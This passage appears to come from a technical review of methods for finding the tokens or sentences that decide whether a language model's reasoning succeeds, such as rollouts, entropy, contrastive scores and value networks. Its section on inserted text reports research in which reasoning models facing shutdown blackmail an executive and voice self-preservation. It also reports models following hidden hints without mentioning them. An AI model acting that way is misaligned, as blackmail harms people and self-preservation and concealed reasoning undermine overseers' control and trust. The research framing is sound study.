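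The gains do not show that the scores find critical tokens. None of the methods compared with cDPO weights tokens at random or by the model's ordinary probabilities, and Lin and colleagues also doubled cDPO's learning rate to compensate for the smaller weights. Training on the cliffs that Ko and colleagues found with rollouts gave about the same accuracy on GSM8K, so quite different choices of token can produce similar results.

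Lin and colleagues already had rollout-based critical tokens for 199 wrong trajectories, so they could easily have checked this directly by counting how often the lowest score fell on one of those tokens. The January 2025 revision does not include this count.

### Does it really cost 0.002% as much?

Lin and colleagues estimate, by counting forward passes, that contrastive estimation takes as little as 0.002% of the compute of rollouts on GSM8K. Rollouts take 581,425 passes for each of 7,500 wrong solutions, one pass per generated token. Contrastive estimation takes 78,393 passes to train the two copies and 15,000 to score all 7,500 solutions.

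However, each of those 93,393 passes covers a whole solution of about 135 tokens, while a pass in a rollout produces one token. The count also omits the 64 solutions per problem that supply the training data. The table corrects for both, using their figures and the estimated length:

| What the count includes | Tokens | Share of rollout cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training and scoring, with each pass counted as one token | 93,393 | 0.002% |
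| Training and scoring, at 135 tokens per pass | 12.6 million | 0.3% |
| The same, plus 64 sampled solutions per problem | 77 million | 1.8% |
| Rollouts after every token | 4.4 billion | 100% |

This figure is calculated rather than measured. The share of computing time could be lower, because hardware processes existing text faster than it generates new text. Even at 1.8%, the method uses less than one-fiftieth of the compute needed for a full set of curves.

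The method uses most of that compute before it scores any solutions. Sampling and training take about 75 million tokens, as many as full curves for 130 GSM8K solutions. Contrastive estimation therefore suits large training sets, but rollouts are better for explaining a few failures. The saving is also smaller relative to Pivotal Token Search. If one token causes the whole loss, the search generates at most about 80,000 tokens for a 135-token solution, so contrastive estimation would reduce compute by a factor of less than eight.

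### Later contrastive signals

*Beyond Entropy* (2026) compares a contrastive signal with rollouts. For tokens at different values of the signal, it samples 16 completions from the prefix that ends with the token. The completions succeed 57% of the time where the signal is neutral and still succeed about 48% of the time where it is strongly negative, so the signal carries some information, but it is limited. The test also measures the success rate only after each token, not before it, so some of the strongly negative tokens may come after the model has already gone wrong.

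*CEPO* (2026) compares each token's probability under two teacher models, one for the correct answer and one for a wrong answer. In its examples, the signal is strongest on key algebra and on the final answer. But the earlier text has usually determined the outcome before the final answer appears, so a token can fit a wrong answer much better than the correct one without having caused the failure.

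### Rewording the question

Shi and colleagues have a procedure that works without a known answer. Its candidates are the positions where rewording the question changes the model's top token. They use four rewordings of each mathematics question. The original solution was decoded greedily, so each of its tokens was the model's top choice under the original wording.

To choose among the candidates, they take the new top token's probability under the rewording and subtract the original token's probability under the same rewording. For instance, if "winning" rises to 0.7 and "subtracting" falls to 0.1, the difference is 0.6. They pick the position with the largest difference under any rewording. In a problem about a card game, replacing "subtracting" with "winning" led the model to the correct answer.

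They used rollouts to check the candidates in 200 wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, 100 to GSM8K problems and 100 to MATH problems. They took candidates from the early steps, tested a random 40% of them in each of ten runs, and did the same for random tokens. Many candidates had ratios near zero, and the ratios stayed low over the next five to ten tokens.

This is the closest any of these methods comes to a test on wrong trajectories, but it measures the level of the ratio rather than the drop. Once a model has made a mistake, a reworded question may prompt it to correct the mistake, which would produce candidates after the answer was lost. The check also covers the candidates in general, not the one the method finally picks. Shi and colleagues located critical tokens exhaustively in another experiment but don't report how often probing found the same ones.

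The rewordings can also change the problem. In one of the paper's examples, a robe takes two bolts of blue fibre and half as much white, for a total of three. One rewording changes this to one and a half times as much white, which makes the total five. If the top token changes after such a rewording, the new token might be the right continuation for a different problem.

### Cutting where the model is uncertain

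Entropy is the most widely used low-compute signal, and calculating it requires only the model's ordinary output. It can help rule out positions where the model was nearly certain of its token, since those tokens cannot cause a large drop in the probability of a correct answer.

High entropy only means that several tokens were plausible. An even split between "so" and "thus" has the same entropy as an even split between "owed" and "paid", but only the second choice is likely to change the answer. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) also stresses that entropy describes the distribution at a position, not the token drawn from it. Entropy is therefore the same whether the model wrote the harmful token or the helpful one.

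*EntroCoT* uses entropy to decide where to run rollouts. It divides a solution into thirds, places more cuts in the thirds with more high-entropy positions, and spreads the cuts out within each third. This splits the solution into five segments, and *EntroCoT* runs eight rollouts from each cut. It keeps the solution for training only if the fraction of correct rollouts never falls from one cut to the next.

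The paper compares this with two simpler ways of placing the cuts. The table shows average accuracy on six benchmarks after training on the solutions each version kept:

| Placement of cuts | Llama-3.1-8B, MetaMathQA | Llama-3.1-8B, NuminaMath | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MetaMathQA | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, NuminaMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 25.9% | 32.5% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Random | 24.6% | 33.1% | 25.3% | 40.7% |
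| High entropy, not spread out | 25.5% | 32.8% | 25.4% | 39.2% |
| High entropy, spread out | 28.3% | 35.2% | 27.6% | 46.1% |

High-entropy cuts did no better than random ones overall until they were also spread out, although the paper calls entropy the key driver of the improvement. The paper doesn't test cuts that are spread out but chosen without using entropy. Eight rollouts per cut is also a small sample for this filter. If a solution's success probability stayed at 0.5 throughout, sampling error alone would make the filter reject it about 89% of the time.

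*ExTra* (2026) measures the link with rollouts more directly. On 600 prefixes from hard problems, the average entropy of a prefix had a within-problem correlation of −0.229 with its estimated success probability. This was the strongest correlation among 21 measures, but it accounts for only about 5% of the variation. It also describes whole prefixes, so it does not test whether entropy can locate a drop in that probability. *CreditFilter* (2026) is more cautious and uses measured fork probabilities to decide which entropy ranks should get more weight in training.

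### Swapping tokens in correct solutions

Ruan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning*, look for tokens that a correct solution needs, rather than tokens that ruin a solution. They start from correct greedy solutions to GSM8K problems. At each position, they replace the original token with the second most probable one and continue greedily, then do the same with the third. If both continuations end in a wrong answer, they call the original token critical. Between 6.7% and 11.6% of tokens were critical, depending on the model.

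Two continuations per token take far less compute than 64. Eight A100 GPUs, running all positions in parallel, processed 1,000 solutions from Qwen2.5-7B in half an hour, or about 14 seconds of GPU time per solution. Ko and colleagues needed an average of 34 minutes per GSM1K trajectory, although with different models and software.

The test forces the model to write tokens that it might almost never choose. If the model copies the number 125 from a question with near certainty, replacing a digit will probably ruin the answer, so the digit is critical even though the model was unlikely to get it wrong. More than 80% of the critical tokens from Qwen2.5-7B were numbers. Their average probability was 0.905, and a token can raise the success probability by at most 1 minus its own probability. At least half of them must therefore fall short of the 0.2 change that Abdin and colleagues used to define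 a pivotal token.

Entropy barely separated these critical tokens from the others. It averaged 0.196 for the critical tokens and 0.211 for the others in Qwen2.5-7B, and 1.705 and 1.671 in Llama-3.1-8B. This is further evidence that different signals pick out different tokens.

When Ruan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B only on the critical tokens, it averaged 59.2% over 11 mathematics benchmarks, compared with 52.8% when trained on all tokens and 55.4% when trained on an equal share of high-entropy tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gain over training on all tokens was only 0.5 points. They did not compare their critical tokens with sampled rollouts.

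### Predicting the success probability

A value network can predict the success probability at every token in one pass, but ordinary ones are often inaccurate. In *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026) add other attempts at the same question, each marked right or wrong, to the network's input before the solution. The network can use these to estimate roughly how often the model succeeds and which approaches tend to fail.

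The network was trained on groups of 32 attempts per question from Qwen3-1.7B. Its input must exclude the outcome of the solution it is judging. When that outcome was included, the network learned to copy it to every token, which made its predictions useless.

For a 20,000-token solution, 32 complete attempts take about 640,000 generated tokens, compared with 12.8 billion for a full curve. Training the network and reading the long input require additional compute, but analysing many solutions this way would still take far less compute overall.

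The comparison with rollouts is small. Manvi and colleagues took 16 trajectories, chose nine evenly spaced positions in each and ran eight rollouts from every position.

| Prediction error | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without other attempts | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| With other attempts | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The other attempts clearly help. But if these figures are squared errors, as the paper describes them, 0.12 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.35 in the success probability. Sampling error in the eight rollouts accounts for part of that, contributing up to 0.03 to the squared error. Nine positions in a long solution are also too few to show whether the predicted curve falls at the right token. The paper prints four examples where the curve changes at a plausible place, such as an arithmetic slip.

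The training results are more encouraging. Manvi and colleagues credited each token with the change in predicted value at that token, and accuracy on AIME 2025 reached 29.3%. Accuracy was 11.5% with an ordinary value network used in the same way and 19.0% with GRPO, which gives every token in a solution equal credit. But learned values do not always help. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) tested two ways of using a learned value network on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Averaged over 24 seeds, both ended within one percentage point of training on the final outcome alone.

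### Asking the model where it went wrong

The simplest approach is to ask the model to find its own mistake. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) has a model write its reasoning in separate steps. When an attempt fails, the same model reads the steps and names the first wrong one. Training then samples several new continuations from just before that step.

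In programming tasks, where attempts averaged about 17 steps, about half of the steps OLMo-3-7B chose were at or before the one that Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, identified as the failure. From these steps, at least one of four new continuations succeeded 28.7% of the time, compared with 16.3% when the model chose a later step.

"At or before" is a lenient standard, since a model could meet it every time by naming the first step. The continuations test whether the chosen point is a good place to restart, not how much the named step lowered the chance of success. The comparison is also with another model's judgment of where the mistake is, which may not be where the pivotal token is.

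Training from self-chosen steps still beat GRPO on most of the benchmarks, while training from random steps did about as well as GRPO. On the programming tasks, training from self-chosen steps reached the same pass rate two to three times faster than either alternative.

### How the signals compare

| Signal | What it measures | Extra training | Known answer | Comparison with rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
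| Contrastive estimation | Whether a token is more typical of wrong solutions, and how rare it is | Two copies of the model | Needed to sort the training solutions | None reported |
| Rewording the question | Whether the wording changes the top token | None | Not needed | Ratios after candidate tokens in 200 wrong solutions |
| Entropy | How many tokens were plausible | None | Not needed | Average entropy of 600 prefixes |
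| Greedy token swaps | Whether two likely alternatives both fail | None | Needed | None reported |
| In-context value learning | Predicted success probability | A value network | Needed to mark the attempts | 144 positions, eight rollouts each |
| Self-localization | Which step the model considers wrong | None | Needed to know that the attempt failed | Four continuations from each chosen step |

None of these comparisons uses rollouts after every token, so they can't measure how many large drops a signal detects. Ko and colleagues have released their rollouts for 1,610 trajectories, which provide the data for such a test. The 80 cliff tokens that lowered the ratio by more than 0.5 would make good targets, since sampling error alone rarely produces a drop that large.

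A signal would be useful if it usually placed the right token among its top ten. A researcher could then run 64 rollouts from just before each of those ten tokens and 64 from just after. For a 300-token solution, that would take 1,280 rollouts instead of 19,200.

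## Does the ratio measure a token's causal influence on the answer?

Comparing the success ratios after two different tokens at the same position measures the causal effect of choosing one token over the other on this model's chance of a correct answer, given the preceding text. Calling a token the cause of a wrong answer is usually a stronger claim, which the ratio alone often can't support.

### Why rollouts count as an experiment

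Finished solutions alone cannot show whether a word like "wait" helps or harms, because they do not separate causes from symptoms. Rollouts can, because the researcher fixes the text up to a position, puts one token there in some runs and a different token in others, and lets the model continue. A language model computes its internal state from the text it receives, so only the text carries over from the original run. Any difference in success rate beyond sampling error must therefore come from the token.

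In the worked example, the success probability is 0.219 after token 4. If the model had a 0.4 chance of writing that token, the success probability after the alternatives averages 0.844. Writing token 4 instead of another token therefore lowers the success probability by 62.5 percentage points. The drop from before token 4 to after it is only 37.5 points, because it equals this causal effect multiplied by 0.6, the chance that the model would have written another token.

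We can also use these rates to put a lower bound on the chance that a different token would have saved a particular failed run. Of every 100 runs through token 4, about 78 fail, compared with about 16 of every 100 through the alternatives. Even if those 16 would have failed either way, the other 62 failures would not have happened with a different token. So if a run through token 4 has failed, there is at least about an 80% chance (62/78) that another token would have saved it.

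Bachmann and colleagues used the ratio to steer a model. At each point they sampled several possible next pieces of a solution, ran rollouts from each, and kept the piece with the highest success rate. In the examples they show, the success rate then rose much more steadily than in ordinary solutions. Selecting for a high success rate guarantees some of that rise, but the result still shows that choosing text by its ratio can influence the outcome.

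### The same experiment on whole sentences

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of experiment on sentences. They chose ten MATH problems that R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model, solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one wrong solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, they compared 100 rollouts that kept the sentence against 100 in which the model wrote a new one in its place.

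One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model at first worked toward an answer of 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary once its leading zero is dropped. The success rate declined from the sixth sentence to the twelfth, then rose sharply at the thirteenth, where the model set out to convert the number to decimal. That sentence affects the answer through the calculations that follow it, and rollouts capture this effect because they let the model carry out those calculations.

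Some earlier studies instead interrupted the model and made it answer at once. When Bogdan and colleagues tried this, calculations seemed to matter most, whereas plans and expressions of doubt mattered more in the rollouts. Both results can be right. A calculation changes what the model would answer immediately, but once the model has a plan it will usually do the calculation anyway, so the eventual answer depends more on the plan.

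### Losses that a token inherits

If 2% of rollouts succeed after a comma and 2% succeeded before it, the comma did no harm, however bad its ratio is. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme case from a hiring task in which Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview applicants for a mid-level IT job. When the model wrote "Therefore, the answer is no", it decided no 99% of the time, but the sentence itself had almost no effect because the earlier reasoning had already settled the decision.

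To find sentences that did have an effect, they generated 500 decisions for each version of eight CVs. They then had the model continue once from every sentence and averaged the results over groups of similar sentences. The largest effects were modest and not very obvious. On one CV, the sentence "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the chance of a yes by 7.5 percentage points, perhaps because the bar is lower for an interview than for a job. On another, mentioning that the applicant was bilingual lowered the chance of a yes by 5.9 points.

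The drop subtracts whatever a token inherited, which answers this objection for the comma. It works less well when an earlier token made a later one harmful. Suppose a model defines r as the diameter of a circle instead of the radius. It normally remembers to halve r, so the ratio barely changes after the definition. This time it writes πr², and the ratio falls sharply. The same formula would have been correct if r were the radius, so both choices were necessary for the error, but nearly the whole drop is assigned to the formula.

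### Two mistakes that would each ruin the answer

Suppose a problem has two risky steps. The model miscopies a number 20% of the time and later fails to double a result 50% of the time. Either error makes the answer wrong, and the model never corrects it. At the start, its chance of answering correctly is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

| Solution | Start | After copying | After doubling | Drop at the forgotten doubling |
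|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgets to double only | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Miscopies and forgets to double | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The forgotten doubling is the same mistake in both solutions, but it accounts for the whole loss in one and none of it in the other. In the solution with both mistakes, the miscopied number accounts for the whole loss because it came first. Correcting that number and leaving the rest of the text unchanged would still give a wrong answer.

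Ordinary rollouts never test that last case, because they rewrite everything after the cut. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not yet properly handle causes that are each sufficient. One remedy is to test all four combinations of the two steps and divide the loss between the mistakes using the Shapley value from game theory, which would assign half to each here. However, the number of combinations doubles with each additional mistake, and some combinations require text that the model never wrote.

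For some purposes, the first mistake is the right one to identify. A program that restarts the solution has to go back to a point before the miscopied number, whatever happened later. A teacher who wants a list of the mistakes would need information besides the curve.

### The same idea in other words

Suppose a model has misread Mathilda's installment as her whole debt. It writes "owed" half the time and "borrowed" the other half, and 10% of rollouts succeed after either word, so the drop at each word is zero. If the model had read the question correctly, 90% of rollouts might have succeeded. The misreading lowers the success rate by 80 points, but the drop at either word doesn't measure this, because the other word leads to the same misreading.

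Bogdan and colleagues dealt with this by comparing a sentence only with replacements that differ from it in meaning. They used a second model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers, and counted two sentences as different if the similarity of their lists was below 0.8. Half of the replacements count as different by construction, because 0.8 is the median similarity between originals and replacements in their data. Replacements for calculations were often close to the originals. They warn that the estimate becomes unreliable with fewer than about ten replacements that count as different.

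An idea can also reappear several sentences later. Macar and colleagues resampled a solution each time the idea reappeared, until it no longer did, and counted the attempts. They applied this to a fictional scenario in which a company plans to shut down an AI assistant and the assistant finds emails about an executive's affair. Four reasoning models, all with at least 32 billion parameters, sometimes responded with blackmail. The researchers took 20 such responses from each model and ran 100 rollouts per sentence.

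Replacing each sentence only once made all kinds of sentence seem about equally important. In continuations where the replaced idea never returned, sentences stating plans had the clearest effect. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after one to four replacements and had almost no effect on the decision.

However, the measure that revealed it is less clearly causal than an ordinary rollout. If a researcher keeps only the continuations in which a plan to blackmail never returns, the model will have changed course for another reason in some of them. The plan's absence is then partly a result of that change, not its cause. Comparing a sentence with different replacements at the same position avoids this problem, because the selection depends only on the replacement and not on the text that follows.

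A researcher can also apply the token-ratio method to groups of tokens, comparing all those that express the misreading with those that express the correct reading. But the researcher has to decide which tokens belong together, because the rollouts don't determine this.

### Mistakes the model is almost certain to make

Suppose a model counting the primes below 100 has a 99.9% chance of stating that 91 is prime, although 91 = 7 × 13. Suppose also that its final answer is always wrong after this mistake, but is right 90% of the time if it states that 91 is not prime. The probability of success before the statement is then 0.001 × 0.9, or 0.09%, and the mistake reduces it to zero. This drop is less than 0.1 percentage points, as the limit on drops requires, but correcting the mistake would raise the probability of success by 90 points.

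A drop therefore marks a place where the model could easily have sampled something else and done better. Looking for drops will miss the mistakes that a model makes nearly every time, which may be the ones its developers most want to find.

A researcher can still compare the two tokens here by forcing the model to state that 91 is not prime and measuring the 90-point effect directly. But the model would write that correct statement only once in a thousand attempts, and models can react strangely to text that they would not have written.

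### How models react to inserted text

Macar and colleagues tested this in the blackmail scenario by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to hesitate. Sentences written by hand, by other models or by the same model in a different context changed the blackmail rate very little. Sentences with the same meaning that the model itself had sampled at that position lowered the rate much more, and for some targets they eliminated blackmail. Inserting a sentence can therefore make an idea look unimportant just because the model ignored text that was out of place.

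The result may not hold in mathematics. On MATH problems, the handwritten sentences failed to visibly affect the next stretch of text 9% of the time, compared with 32% for sentences the model had sampled. Theron's inserted "Wait" sentences also often led models to correct a mathematical error.

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), von Recum, Girrbach and Akata edited correct solutions from nine reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used 600 mathematics problems that every model had solved, along with science and logic problems. They made seven kinds of edit, including a wrong step, an invented fact and a paragraph from Wikipedia, at five points in each solution, and sampled eight continuations each time. In most cases, a majority of the continuations still reached the correct answer. Two of the 32-billion-parameter models stayed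 above 99% even after five wrong steps separated by some of the models' own reasoning.

A false statement therefore often doesn't prevent a model from reaching the correct answer. But the models could solve these problems comfortably, and the mistakes came from another model. In Theron's experiment, models recovered from their own first wrong step at most 21% of the time. Those models were not trained to check their reasoning at length, which probably explains part of the difference. A model's own mistake may also be harder to recover from, because whatever led to it is still there.

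Of the edits that von Recum and colleagues tested, paraphrasing did the most consistent damage, even though it changed no facts. They had another model paraphrase the solution so far, and checked 100 of the paraphrases by hand to confirm that the meaning was the same. The paraphrases removed expressions of doubt. In the text that models wrote afterward, about 8% of sentences expressed doubt, compared with about 15% in untouched solutions. The reasoning became about 60% shorter for three models, but more than three times as long for two others.

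Style can affect the answer even when the content stays the same. A drop at "so" or "clearly" may be real, because a confident phrase can lead to fewer checks in the passage that follows. Reading the curve as a record of mathematical errors would misinterpret such a drop. On logic problems, adding "Wait" after an edit had the opposite effect. It helped most when the edit had started an unrelated train of thought early in the solution. In that case, the share of problems with a correct majority rose by 20.5 percentage points, compared with about three points or less for the other six edits at the same point.

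### What the model computes before it writes

A correct solution can have a ratio of 1 from beginning to end whether or not the model needed the reasoning it wrote. The model might have been able to give the answer immediately, or it might have needed a long multiplication that it always gets right. Bachmann and colleagues point out that a flat curve does not mean that a model can skip a step. The ratio shows only that the step caused no difficulty.

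Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tried to separate such cases in DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-120B. They used three methods to predict a model's final answer from part of its reasoning:

- a probe, a small classifier that they trained on the model's internal activations
- a prompt that made the model answer immediately
- another language model that read the text and reported whether it had committed to an answer

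On MMLU-Redux, whose multiple-choice questions mostly require recall, the probe and the immediate answers were accurate long before the text revealed the answer. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses, the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. For one question about the term "New World Order", the model went through all four options three times while the probe's prediction stayed the same.

On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe by contrast started near chance and improved as the text progressed. Boppana and colleagues measured the gap between how the probe's accuracy and the text reader's accuracy changed over the reasoning. A gap of 0 means that they changed together. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so it shrank on the harder questions but did not disappear.

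If the model's internal state already determines the answer, the rollouts will show it, because each one starts from the same text and so recreates that state. But they do not show how the model arrived at that answer, or whether it needed the reasoning text to get there. A probe does not fully settle this either, since activations can contain information the model does not use.

The order of events is also unclear. In DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations of an answer were about twice as likely to appear in the text shortly after the probe's prediction shifted as at other times. This pattern disappeared on GPQA-Diamond, and in GPT-OSS-120B the reconsiderations tended to come before the shift. So when a ratio changes at "wait", the word may have started the change or only followed it.

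Bogdan and colleagues examined internal links between sentences by blocking the model's attention to one sentence and measuring how its predictions changed in later ones. The results agreed only loosely with the rollouts, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is natural because blocking attention aims to measure direct links, whereas rollouts include every indirect route through the text. Blocking also puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

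### A cause outside the solution

Sometimes the main cause of the answer is in the question. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is B. They found 40 questions where the hint made the model choose the hinted answer at least ten percentage points more often, and for each they picked a solution that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied the solution into a prompt without the hint, one sentence at a time, and ran 100 rollouts from each point.

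The hinted answer usually became more common gradually, with no single sentence responsible. The hint affected many small decisions, including whether to reconsider, and the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen the hint. A search for one pivotal token would miss this influence or pick out whichever small step happened to look largest.

The experiment also shows how to extend the rollout method. The researchers removed the hint from the prompt but kept the text, so they could measure what the text contributed by itself. If the hint had stayed in the prompt, the curve would have combined the effects of the hint and the text.

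### The same text under another policy

A success probability depends on both the text and the policy that continues it. von Recum and colleagues illustrated this by having one model continue another's edited reasoning from 30% of the way through. The table shows how often a majority of the continuations were correct.

| Model that continued the solution | Begun by R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Begun by R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Begun by QwQ-32B |
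|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 65.3% | 67.5% | 67.1% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 90.8% | 94.0% | 93.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 97.1% | 98.4% | 99.3% |

Changing the model that continued the reasoning made a difference of about 30 points, while changing the model that began it made a difference of about two to three. A token may look disastrous when the smallest model continues from it but harmless when QwQ-32B does. The text can matter more on harder problems. Bachmann and colleagues found that the first 20% of a stronger model's reasoning could substantially improve a weaker model's results on problems it had previously failed to solve. In the comparison above, every model had already solved every problem, so a better beginning could add little.

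Temperature changes a drop even when the token's effect stays the same. Suppose a position has two possible tokens. The good one has probability 0.6 and leads to success 90% of the time, and the bad one has probability 0.4 and leads to success 20% of the time.

| Temperature | Probability of the bad token | Success before the choice | Drop at the bad token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
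| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Near 0 | Almost 0 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

The difference between the two tokens is 0.70 in every row. The drop grows because the model becomes less likely to choose the bad token. (In practice, temperature also affects the rest of the text, so the two success rates would change as well.)

A length limit can make a slow recovery count as a failure. After von Recum and colleagues inserted a Wikipedia paragraph, QwQ-32B usually got back to the right answer, but its reasoning was 167% longer on average. Under a limit of twice the original length, a recovery that long would count as a wrong answer. A researcher might then conclude that the paragraph had left the model unable to solve the problem, when it had only made the reasoning longer.

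### Lucky guesses and hopeless problems

A checker that looks only at the final answer counts a lucky guess as a success. Bachmann and colleagues looked for correct AIME 2024 solutions in which the ratio stayed near 0 until very late and then jumped. The examples they read were nearly always guesses, and sometimes the model wrote that it was guessing. Late jumps occurred in 20% of the correct solutions from Qwen2.5-1.5B, 14% of those from Qwen2.5-7B and none of those from Qwen3-32B.

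Guesses can mislead a search for pivotal tokens in wrong solutions too. Suppose a model's reasoning has failed and it eventually picks at random from four plausible numbers, one of which is correct. About 16 of 64 rollouts will still succeed, so the ratio stays near 0.25 until the model writes its guess. If the guess is wrong, the ratio falls to 0 at that token. The drop is large enough to count as a cliff, although the reasoning failed much earlier and the token was wrong only by chance.

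Multiple-choice questions with four options inherently have this problem, because a ratio of 0.25 may mean that the model is guessing. On an open question, the same ratio would usually mean that the model has some idea of how to reach the answer. To reduce the effect of guessing in their tests, von Recum and colleagues kept at most 20 mathematics problems for each answer, after finding that the 20 most common answers made up 53% of the total. A checker that also assessed the reasoning would help more, but it would have to read every rollout.

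At the other extreme, when a model almost never solves a problem, the ratio has little room to fall. In the 30 AIME solutions from Llama-3.2-1B, it stayed below 0.05. Across all the problem sets in *Cliff Tokens*, 52.5% of that model's wrong solutions never reached a ratio of 0.18, the smallest drop that can count as a cliff. The curve for such a solution would be nearly flat even if the solution were full of mistakes. A stronger model could continue these solutions and produce a more informative curve, but that curve would describe what the stronger model can repair.

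### Which wrong answer?

The correctness ratio groups all wrong answers together. Suppose it falls to 0.2 at some token. The incorrect 80% of rollouts might all give the same answer, which would suggest that the token committed the model to a particular mistake. They might also give 30 different answers, which would suggest that the model no longer has a reliable way to proceed. A majority vote over many rollouts would fail in the first case but might well succeed in the second.

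Bigelow and colleagues measure the probability of each answer separately. In their actress example, a correctness ratio would have shown the fall at the 34th token, but not that nearly all the probability had moved from Robin Tunney to Mia Sara.

That example also shows that a model's most probable next token can lead away from its most likely answer. The researchers had generated the solution greedily, so every token in it was the most probable one at its position. Yet the token that led to Mia Sara must have had a probability below about one half, or Mia Sara would already have been the most likely answer before it. Several less probable continuations apparently led, in total, to the correct name, Robin Tunney, more often.

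In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) cut each solution after 75% of its tokens, had the model finish it once more and checked whether it reached the same answer. They tested five reasoning models on one set of science problems and three mathematics competitions. Each cell below gives the percentage of correct answers that the model reached again, followed by the percentage of wrong answers that it reached again.

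| Model | FrontierScience-Olympiad | HMMT 2026 | AIME 2025 | Brumo 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66 / 22 | 88 / 48 | 96 / 62 | 84 / 57 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 55 / 14 | 78 / 30 | 88 / 43 | 83 / 39 |
| Nemotron3-30B | 51 / 25 | 80 / 40 | 75 / 38 | 76 / 15 |
| Nemotron2-9B | 45 / 38 | 79 / 50 | 70 / 43 | 81 / 55 |
| Ministral3-14B | 56 / 26 | 75 / 32 | 77 / 26 | 76 / 24 |

Correct answers recurred more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations. In 17 of them, wrong answers recurred less than half the time, so the last quarter of the text often still determined which answer the model gave. These rates do not show how many of the changed answers were correct. At the 75% mark, a model could have no chance of reaching the correct answer but still vary widely in which wrong answer it gives, and a correctness ratio of 0 would not show that variation.

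The method doesn't require the correct answer, so it can help choose among solutions to a new problem. Iwase and colleagues use a vote that gives more weight to answers that come back. For GPT-OSS-120B on the science problems, correct answers came back 66% of the time and wrong ones 22%. At those rates, if only two answers are possible, a weighted vote over many solutions picks the correct answer whenever more than about 25% of single attempts are right, while an ordinary majority vote needs more than 50%. In their experiments, the weighted vote matched the best accuracy of ordinary voting with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens.

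The repeated answer is only a moderately reliable sign that a particular solution is correct. Given a correct and a wrong solution to the same problem, it typically ranks the correct one higher about 70% of the time. Part of this success may have little to do with the prefix. A problem usually has one correct answer and many wrong ones, so a particular wrong answer would often take many attempts to reappear even if the model started again from the question. Comparing the repeated answers with those from new solutions would show how much the first 75% of the text contributes.
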